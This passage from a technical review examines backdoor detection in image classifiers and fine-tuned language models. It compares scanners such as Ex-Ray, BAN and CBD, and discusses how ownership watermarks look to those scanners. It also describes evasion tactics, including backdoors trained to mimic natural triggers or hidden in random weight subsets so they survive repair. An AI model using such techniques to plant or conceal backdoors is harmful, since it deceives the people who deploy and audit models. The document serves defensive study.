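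Ex-Ray can remove most false alarms even when the search allows very large triggers. To find composite triggers, which combine features of two ordinary classes, Liu and colleagues let ABS use patches of 600 pixels in 1,024-pixel images. ABS flagged all 20 clean models as well as all 5 backdoored ones. Ex-Ray then cleared 16 of the clean models and none of the backdoored ones. In one backdoored model, where a car together with an airplane triggered the label "bird", the recovered trigger had wheels, which birds lack. In similar tests, Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms from 17 of 20 clean models to 3 for reflection triggers, and from 16 of 17 to 3 for hidden triggers, but missed one backdoored model in each test. Each test had only five or six backdoored models, so the detection rates are very uncertain.

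Ex-Ray adds about 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds that ABS needs. Comparison methods that need less computation did worse overall. DeepLIFT, an existing technique that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, left only 11 false alarms for polygon triggers in round 2, but it kept just 152 detections, against 198 for Ex-Ray.

### Planted triggers that use the target's own features

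Ex-Ray necessarily fails when a planted trigger consists of features that already separate the two classes. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the main difference between victim and target signs was a white border versus a red one, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. The two masks overlapped, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural. A better optimiser would not fix this, because Ex-Ray compared the features correctly, and a trigger's features don't show whether someone planted it.

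An attacker can try to make planted triggers resemble natural ones. Liu and colleagues trained backdoored models so that images with the trigger produced nearly the same internal values as images of the target class. Ex-Ray still caught the backdoored models, but the share of 20 clean models it flagged rose from 0 to 20%, and to 65% with the strongest usable version of the attack. The attack doesn't change the clean models, so false alarms presumably rose because Ex-Ray needed looser thresholds to keep catching the backdoored ones. The strongest version lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice. When the false alarm rate was 20%, accuracy fell by only one or two points.

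Ex-Ray also makes the reverse mistake of treating a natural trigger as planted. In one clean model, two classes had such similar symbols that almost any small disturbance made the model classify one as the other. The trigger ABS found did not resemble the target class's symbol, so Ex-Ray treated it as planted. The random-looking natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in a ResNet-50 might well cause the same error.

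### Comparing a model with a repaired copy

Repair may also affect planted and natural triggers differently. Liu and colleagues took five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models and retrained them to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found. The average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points compared with 1.0 for the backdoored models.

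Calibrated trigger inversion, which Lukas and Kerschbaum propose, builds on a difference of this kind. It first makes a copy f* of the suspect model f and repairs it with a small set of trusted images. The repair keeps the weights close to the original and preserves accuracy on the trusted images, but pushes the model's internal representation of each class away from where it was. This should disrupt any behaviour that the trusted images do not exercise, including a planted backdoor. For each class c, the method then searches for a trigger T that minimises

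ℓ(f(x + T), c) + ℓ(f*(x + T), y)

where y is the correct label of x. The first term rewards a trigger that works on the original, and the second rewards one that has no effect on the repaired copy. A weakness common to both models satisfies the first term but not the second, so it should cancel out.

The score for a class is the drop in the trigger's success rate after repair. A natural trigger that works on 95% of images in both models scores 0, while a planted one that falls from 99% to 4% scores 0.95. The highest score among the classes is the model's score. (The algorithm as printed subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy on the correct labels instead. A trigger that worked perfectly before repair and not at all afterwards would then score 0, so this is probably a slip.)

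Lukas and Kerschbaum tested the method on ResNet-18 classifiers with six types of planted trigger. The AUC was:

| Planted trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Patch, partly hidden during training | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Blended picture, partly hidden during training | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Reflection | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Warping | 0.65 | 0.63 |

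With patch triggers, the method did better than Neural Cleanse at every amount of poisoned data Lukas and Kerschbaum tried. But an AUC of 0.76 is too low for practical use. If the scores of clean and backdoored models were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 90% of the backdoored models would also flag about 61% of the clean ones. The ImageNet results look much better, but each experiment used only three models, and they repeated it three times. They don't report a false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

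Weak backdoors are hard to detect this way. With five poisoned images on CIFAR-10, a patch worked 69% of the time and the detection AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 20 poisoned images, the patch worked 99% of the time and the AUC rose to 0.80. An attacker who controls the whole training process can also make a backdoor hard to repair by storing it in a small random subset of the weights. Triggers for these backdoors still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the AUC was at most 0.66. Detection can still work when repair fails. Backdoors in CLIP, a large model that connects images and text, mostly survived a repair with 1% of the training data, but the method still detected them reliably.

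The claim that natural weaknesses cancel remains largely untested, since Lukas and Kerschbaum say they did not evaluate natural backdoors. The repair experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, because the natural triggers more than doubled in size, though the repair method was different. A natural trigger no longer cancels if the repair weakens it substantially. The search also selects triggers that work before the repair and fail after it, so it will tend to pick out any natural weakness the repair removed.

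### Separating benign features from the rest

BTI-DBF starts from the features a model needs for its ordinary task. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, split the network into a part A that computes features and a part B that turns them into a label. (They are a different group from Xu, Liu and colleagues, who wrote *BAN*.) They then look for a feature mask m that minimises

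ℓ(B(m·A(x)), y) − ℓ(B((1 − m)·A(x)), y)

over a few clean images. The masked features alone should give the right answer, and the remaining ones a wrong answer. In a second step, they train a network that alters images so that the benign features stay the same while the others change as much as possible. A limit on the total change keeps the altered image close to the original.

In principle this should exclude many natural triggers. A junco's beak is a feature the model needs to recognise juncos, so it belongs to the benign part, which the altered image must preserve. The method also saves time because it doesn't search class by class. It took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

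Xu, Huang and colleagues designed BTI-DBF to repair models. They checked how often the altered images led to the real target label, using ten backdoored models per attack and five runs on each. The rate was 98 to 100% for all six attacks. Neural Cleanse reached 16 to 18% for the warped, input-specific and colour-reducing triggers, not much above the 10% expected from guessing. Without its first step, which separates the features, BTI-DBF's rate fell to between 22 and 68%. These rates don't show how BTI-DBF behaves on a clean model, which has no target label to find.

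Xu, Liu and colleagues ran that test on BTI-DBF, which could detect simple triggers only after they added a penalty on the mask's size. The version with the penalty flagged 9 of 60 clean CIFAR-10 models as backdoored. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it flagged none of 10 clean models, while the original version flagged 3. On Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes, it detected only 14 of 20 backdoored models.

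The division between benign and suspicious features also depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask could sum to at most 8,192. It summed to 7,898 with a penalty weight of 0.7, 597 with 0.8, and 22 with 0.9, so a small change in the weight moved almost all the features from one group to the other. Xu, Liu and colleagues use a weight of 0.75 in their detector, BAN.

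BAN perturbs the model's weights instead of reconstructing a trigger. It multiplies each weight by a factor close to 1 (between 0.7 and 1.3 for CIFAR-10), chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. It then computes a feature mask as in the improved BTI-DBF and keeps only the features outside it, which should make a backdoored model's errors concentrate in the target class. A small fully connected network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target class when backdoored and 419 when clean, close to the 500 expected from an even split across ten classes.

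BAN raised no false alarms on the 60 clean CIFAR-10 models or on 20 clean models from the two larger datasets, where it also detected all 40 backdoored models. With 80 clean models, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with a false positive rate of up to 3.7%. Some of these models do seem to have contained natural backdoors. UNICORN flagged 20 of the 60 CIFAR-10 models, and 19 of the 200 ImageNet classes are breeds of terrier, the kind of similarity that tends to produce natural triggers. BAN has the best result on clean models among these methods, but its inventors ran the test themselves and chose different limits on the weight changes for different datasets.

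### Thresholds taken from clean models

Each of these methods produces a score, and users must decide which scores are suspicious, a choice that can affect the results more than the method itself. When Xu, Liu and colleagues ran UNICORN with its default settings, it flagged every model, clean or not. After they adjusted its limits, it still flagged 20 of the 60 clean models.

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, set the threshold from clean models and prove a bound on the false positive rate. Their detector takes one correctly classified image x_i from each of the K classes, adds random noise many times, and records how often each label comes up. It then averages these frequencies over the K images and takes the largest:

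s = max over labels k of (1/K) · Σ P(f(x_i + noise) = k)

Suppose there are four classes. If noise never changes a prediction, each label's average is 0.25, so s = 0.25. If a backdoor has brought the region of class 4 so close to images of the other classes that noise pushes 40% of their copies into it, the average for class 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

The user then trains N clean "shadow" models of the same architecture on a small set of clean data and computes s for each. The detector flags the suspect model if its s is higher than that of nearly all the shadow models, which means at least 95 of 100 at a significance level of 5%. Because shadow models trained on little data sometimes score very high, the user may discard the m highest scores as outliers, which lowers the threshold.

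The actual false positive rate depends on which shadow models the user happens to get. Xiang and colleagues prove that this rate tends to be no higher than a random number drawn from the distribution

Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down

and α is the significance level. For N = 100, m = 0 and α = 5%, the average of this distribution is 5.9%, and the rate stays below about 10% with 95% probability. Discarding outliers weakens the guarantee considerably. With m = 20, a share that Xiang and colleagues consider acceptable, the average rises to 25% and the 95% limit to about 32%. The measured rates were lower than that, between 0 and 10% on four datasets.

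The bound requires a shadow model to be at least as likely as a real clean model to exceed any given score. Xiang and colleagues argue that this generally holds because real models learn from more data. A buyer can't verify it for a supplier's model without other clean models that the supplier trained in the same way.

They also prove when detection is certain. If s₀ is the score a model must exceed, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and π the lowest probability, over the K images, that a noisy image with the trigger receives the target label, the detector catches every trigger whose L2 norm is below

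σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s₀) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

For example, σ = 0.5, s₀ = 0.3 and π = 0.95 give a limit of 1.08. This covers only faint triggers, since changing a single pixel from black to white has a norm of 1.73. With triggers of norm 0.75 or less, the detector identified between 72% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the dataset, and the theorem guaranteed detection of between 40% and 98%.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how a threshold can fail when clean models differ in their training. Its detector, which is unrelated to CBD, uses only the weights of fine-tuned language models. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Two unrelated clean models rank the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78), so a raw score is weak evidence of a trigger. The detector therefore compares each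 token's score with the same token's scores in several clean fine-tuned models.

This comparison flagged 2 of 6 clean models, the two trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A lower learning rate generally changes the weights less, which probably explains the result. If fine-tuning typically moves a weight by 4 units and training at the lower rate moves it by 1, the difference of 3 looks like an anomaly although the model has learned nothing unusual. Rescaling every model's weight changes to the same overall size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor. With only six clean models, however, zero false alarms is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%. Rescaling corrects only for the size of the changes, so differences in the data or the architecture could still shift the scores.

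### What the tests leave out

No published test seems to have combined any of these methods with a search beyond the valid pixel range. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the trigger and the strength of photo filters, while BTI-DBF keeps its altered images close to the originals. BAN and CBD do not search for a trigger. CBD's guarantee would not help against the watermark with pixel values of ±2000, whose norm is about 20,800.

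Ex-Ray could process a trigger with extreme values but might well misjudge it. Pixels at −2000 probably produce internal values unlike those of any real image, so a natural trigger with such values would have little in common with the target class and would look planted. Comparing the model with a repaired copy might work better. The repair uses ordinary images, which give the model no new information about extreme pixels, so a natural weakness to them might remain in both copies and cancel out in the comparison. The same could happen to the watermark. Running both filters on the clean models that NeuralCleanse++ flagged would test these predictions.

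All the tests also take their labels from the experimenter, who knows which models were trained on poisoned data. The scanner lacks this information, so it measures something else, such as resemblance to the target class or sensitivity to repair. In the TrojAI models, resemblance usually separates planted triggers from natural ones because the organisers planted polygons and photo filters, which seldom look like the symbol on a sign. It is less reliable for a red polygon on a sign with a red border, or for the backdoor in *DeBackdoor* that works when a ram stands in a meadow. The measured error rates therefore apply to attackers who choose triggers as the experimenters did.

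Liu and colleagues assumed that 17 ImageNet classifiers downloaded from PyTorch's website were clean, though they had not trained the models themselves. The seven detections that Ex-Ray removed for these models were false positives only if the models have no backdoors.

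## What an identified target label means for a watermarked model

The owner of a watermarked model knows the real target label and can check the identified label against it. Li and colleagues did this for the six watermarked models that NeuralCleanse++ had flagged, and the identified label was wrong every time.

### Six wrong labels

The identified label is the class that was easiest to reach in the space the scanner searched. The owner's label is the remainder when the hash of the owner's signature is divided by the number of classes, so every class is about equally likely. The two labels match only by chance unless the search finds the owner's trigger or something close to it, and the search can miss that trigger if another class is easier to reach.

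A scanner that ignored the watermark would therefore still identify the right label in about 10% of ten-class models. If all six models had ten classes, it would be wrong on all of them with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53. Li and colleagues do not report which tasks the six models came from, but the probability could not be much lower than this. Only the activity recognition models have fewer than ten classes, and under the wide range their index averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ten scores with that average and spread cannot include one above 2, so none of the six were activity recognition models. If all six were traffic sign classifiers, with 43 labels, the probability would be 0.87.

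The wrong labels are therefore what guessing would produce, but they do not prove the scanner was guessing. A scanner that identified the right label in 39% of flagged watermarked models would still get six in a row wrong 5% of the time. Showing that the scanner did worse than chance would take 29 flagged ten-class models, all with the wrong label. The result for all 60 watermarked models is firmer. The scan flagged none of them with the right label, which puts its true success rate below about 5%.

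An appendix table in the same paper suggests why the owner's label did not stand out. Li and colleagues tested 50 random foreign watermarks on each of ten watermarked models per task, before any attempt to train them in. In the object classifiers, the inverse block of a foreign watermark produced that watermark's label on 11.0% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 31.3 points. A share that averages 11% can vary that much only if it is nearly always 0% or 100%, since √(0.11 × 0.89) = 0.313. The digit classifiers show the same pattern, with an average of 6.9% and a standard deviation of 25.2 points. (The table's headings swap the two embeddings, as a comparison with the paper's main results shows.)

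The simplest explanation is that almost any block of extreme pixels sends all images to a single class, which matches the foreign watermark's label by chance about one time in ten. These models would then have natural backdoors with masks no larger than the owner's. The table does not show which classes the blocks lead to. If every block led to the owner's label, NeuralCleanse++ should have found that label easily. If the blocks lead to various classes, the owner's label has no unusually small trigger.

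Neural Cleanse can also identify the wrong label when a trigger fills the whole picture. *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack* (Harikumar, Do and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers to respond to pictures of an unrelated object, so that a picture of a cat could make a traffic sign classifier answer "stop". Neural Cleanse flagged six of ten backdoored traffic sign models and three of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models, but never identified the attacker's label. Random guessing would miss all nine labels about 63% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues measured similar flag rates on clean models, 43% for traffic signs and 30% for ten-class tasks, so these nine flags may be ordinary false alarms.

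### Watermarks whose label a scan can find

Neural Cleanse should do much better with a small fixed patch that sends every input to one of the model's ordinary classes, because it searches for this kind of trigger. *Neural Network Laundering* (2020), which proposes a way to remove watermarks, supports this. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reconstructed watermarks that add visible content to an image much as it reconstructs ordinary backdoors. When the watermark consisted of noise or unrelated pictures, the outlier test did not reliably identify the watermarked class.

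No published study seems to have counted how often trigger reverse-engineering identifies the correct target label across many patch-watermarked models. The closest evidence comes from the original Neural Cleanse experiments, in which the real target label had the smallest mask in all six backdoored models. One of these, the "Trojan Watermark" model, has no ownership watermark despite its name, so its correct label is evidence only about large patch triggers.

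Even with the right label, a scanner usually recovers a different trigger from the owner's. In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such a substitute an approximate key. They add random noise to the owner's key, and if the model still outputs the watermark's label, the noisy version counts as an approximate key. The more noise a key tolerates, the more substitutes an attacker could find. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues found that existing watermarks tolerate a lot of noise, and that attackers can use the substitutes to remove a model's watermark.

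Their remedy is to train the model to give the target label to images marked with the owner's key and the correct labels to images marked with approximate keys. Watermarks trained this way withstood six removal attacks. The training should also make the owner's label harder for a scanner to find, because an optimiser that improves its pattern gradually works only if imperfect versions have some effect.

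A scan can identify the right target label even when it recovers the wrong trigger. In the two Trojan models, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger in the wrong part of the image and still identified the right label. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes a system that gives each user a differently watermarked copy of a model, and tests its robustness on 100 copies. The Neural Cleanse trigger with the highest anomaly index had an intersection over union of only 1% with the real watermark. This is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could use the trigger to remove the watermark, as the paper argues, but it does not show whether the scan identified the right label.

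Recovered triggers can also help weaken a watermark they do not reproduce. In *FedTracker* (2022), retraining a model to ignore the triggers found by Neural Cleanse lowered the accuracy of a noise-based watermark to about 70%. The paper suggests that the effect was limited because trigger inversion starts from natural images, whereas the owner's secret inputs were noise.

### Watermarks with no target label to find

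ABS also missed the watermark with pixel values of ±2000 in all ten CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues scanned with it. That watermark targets an ordinary class, but other designs have no single label that a class-by-class scan could identify, even with a perfect optimiser.

A watermark can work without a common target label if each secret input has its own label, as in the design by Adi and colleagues. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) compares trigger sets that share one label with trigger sets that use several. With Adi and colleagues' design, both kinds reached 100% recognition on two architectures and four types of trigger. If a model's watermark has no common target label, a scan for one pattern leading to one class won't find it, except perhaps by accident.

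In another design, the target label lies outside the task's classes. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Leaked the Model?*, developed Decodable Unique Watermarking (DUW) for federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model without sharing their data. A central server sends each client a copy with its own watermark, so that a leaked copy can be traced. To add the watermark, the server:

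1. hides the client's key in a set of images unrelated to the task, using a separate neural network;
2. temporarily replaces the model's final layer with a decoder that has a separate output for each client;
3. trains the rest of the model until the client's images activate that client's output;
4. puts the original final layer back and sends the model to the client.

The finished model has ten outputs for a ten-class task, and none of them is the watermark's target. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices below 2 for both watermarked and unwatermarked models on all three datasets. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the target lies outside the classes Neural Cleanse tries, and because each image carries a different trigger while Neural Cleanse looks for a single pattern. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment does not test them separately. A variant of DUW could be used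 to do so, because it adds a second watermark with similar triggers but an ordinary target, label 0. This second watermark worked on 98.8% of its images. If Neural Cleanse also failed to detect it, the varying triggers would be enough to explain the failure.

A target label can also disappear after training. Li and colleagues adapted a watermarked classifier for German traffic signs to US signs, replacing its final layer. The watermark's target was a German sign that the adapted model could not output. A scan of the US model could not have identified that label, but the watermark was still there. When they gave the model a final layer with the German classes and trained it briefly on clean German signs, the watermark passed verification at 93 to 96%.

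The Domain Watermark has no wrong label. In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to protect datasets without making models trained on them less safe. They object that a backdoor watermark makes a model misclassify images it would otherwise get right, which an adversary could exploit. Their method slightly changes some of the training images and keeps their correct labels. A model trained on this data learns to recognise images in a strange visual style that ordinary models mostly misclassify. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked models classified 90% of such images correctly, compared with 13% for unmarked models.

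Guo, Li and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on this watermark, treating label 0 as the target. The recovered trigger for label 0 was very dense, and its anomaly index was below 2. This is expected, because the watermark does not move images of other classes into label 0, so there was no hidden target for the scan to miss.

*OVLA* (2023) keeps the watermark dormant until the owner applies a secret key to the model's weights. Neural Cleanse found no small trigger in these models or in clean ones. The watermark is inactive in the model as distributed, so scanning that model with a wider pixel range would not help.

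### Verification with the owner's key

The owner of a watermarked model already knows the trigger set, so they do not need to search for a trigger. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) requires a watermarked model to give the predetermined labels on nearly all triggered inputs. This test is much more specific than a scan because the owner must fix both the inputs and the labels beforehand.

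The three designs below use different tests, but each separates the right key from its comparison by a wide margin:

| Watermark | What the owner measures | Result with the right key | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values of ±2000 | Share of inputs that meet the harder of the two conditions | 84% to 98% | None of 1,000 random watermarks reached 80% on unwatermarked models |
| DUW | Share of a client's images that decode to that client's key | 99% to 100% | At most 0.14% for the best-scoring other client |
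| Domain Watermark on CIFAR-10 | Share of restyled images classified correctly | 90% | 13% on unmarked models |

For the first watermark, Li and colleagues generated 1,000 random watermarks and tested them on ten unwatermarked models for each of the six tasks, and none passed. Even if these counted as only 1,000 independent tests per task, the false acceptance rate would be below about 0.3%. By contrast, NeuralCleanse++ flagged 18% of unwatermarked models. Verification takes less than five seconds with a full set of test inputs.

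If the inverse block only had to produce the right label, about 11% of foreign watermarks would have passed on the watermarked object classifiers and about 7% on the digit classifiers, because a block that sends everything to one class sometimes hits the right one. Foreign blocks fail the other condition because they also disrupt predictions they should leave unchanged. Raising the threshold for the label alone would not reject the accidental matches, since they produce the right label on nearly every image.

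The Domain Watermark uses a statistical test in which the owner restyles 100 images and checks whether the model's average probability for the correct class falls by less than 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the probability fell by 0.04 in marked models, giving a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴, and by 0.80 in unmarked ones, giving a p-value of 1.00. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on heavily altered images, raised an unmarked model's accuracy on the restyled images to 30%, but the p-value was still 1.00.

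A watermark key can keep working after someone alters the inputs. In *DeepTracer* (2025), the owner's samples still produced the intended response at least 70.6% of the time after blurring and 64.2% after added noise, above the 20% the paper requires for an ownership claim. Severe cropping pushed the rate below 20%, but it also made the model useless for its ordinary task. The right threshold depends on how unmarked models respond to the same samples, so a 20% threshold in one design is not necessarily more lenient than an 80% threshold in another.

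Verifying a DUW copy requires replacing its final layer, which is impossible if a company offers the model only through an online service. Anyone who learns the pattern of the watermark with extreme pixels can train the model to respond differently to it, so Li and colleagues suggest embedding several watermarks and revealing only one at a time.

### How to read the result of a scan

Suppose an owner has disclosed the watermark's target label, and somebody scans the model with Neural Cleanse or a similar method. Even when the scan raises no flag, one label has the smallest mask, so it is possible to compare labels in every case. There are four outcomes:

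| Model flagged? | Does the label match the owner's? | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The scan may have found the watermark or an approximate key. It does not show who planted it. |
| Yes | No | The flag is a false alarm as far as this watermark is concerned. The model may have a natural backdoor or another planted one. |
| No | Yes | This is a weak hint at most, because one in ten ten-class models would match by chance. |
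| No | No | The scan did not find the watermark, which may still be present. |

If a scan flags a model and identifies the owner's target label, that can be fairly strong evidence of a patch watermark. If Neural Cleanse flags 30% of clean ten-class models, as Choudhary and colleagues found, and the label it identifies is random, about 3% of clean models will be flagged with the owner's label. If it also detected 90% of patch watermarks and identified their labels correctly, such a flag would be 30 times as likely from a watermarked model as from a clean one. The 90% is an assumption, and it would be far too high for watermark designs that Neural Cleanse misses.

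This evidence counts only if the owner committed to the label before the scan. Otherwise, anyone can run the scan first and then claim the label it identifies. Even the signature-based design does not prevent this if the label is the only evidence. The signed text includes a timestamp, so a dishonest claimant could try different timestamps until the resulting label matched. This would take about ten attempts for a ten-class model. Matching the whole pattern as well would be far harder.

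A label also cannot distinguish owners who share it. Yu and colleagues gave 100 clients different 4 × 4 patch watermarks in a ten-class task, so ten clients shared each target label. They could trace fewer than 13% of the copies to the right client. Of the ten clients they examined in one trial, eight were confused with another client, seven of them with one who had the same label. DUW, which gives each client a separate label, traced every copy correctly.

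When the scan flags a different label, the first check is whether the recovered trigger works on new images with pixel values kept in the valid range. If it does, an attacker could exploit it. Neither result is evidence against the owner's claim.

The trigger could also belong to a second watermark that the owner kept in reserve or a rival added. Li and colleagues recreated an earlier patch watermark and then trained a rival's patch into the same models. The rival's watermark worked on 100% of inputs in all four tasks, while the original still worked on 83% for faces and 100% for the other tasks. Such a model has two real target labels, and a scan that identifies either one has found a planted backdoor.

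If NeuralCleanse++ does not flag a model, we learn very little about whether the model has the watermark with extreme pixels. If the model was equally likely to be watermarked or clean before the scan, passing would raise the probability of a watermark from 50% to about 52%, and even that small change could be due to chance. Passing the scan would be more informative for a patch watermark, because Neural Cleanse should usually find one.

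If the owner's key works, the watermark is present regardless of the scan's result. But the key tests only the behaviour it was made for, so a model can pass verification and still contain an attacker's backdoor.
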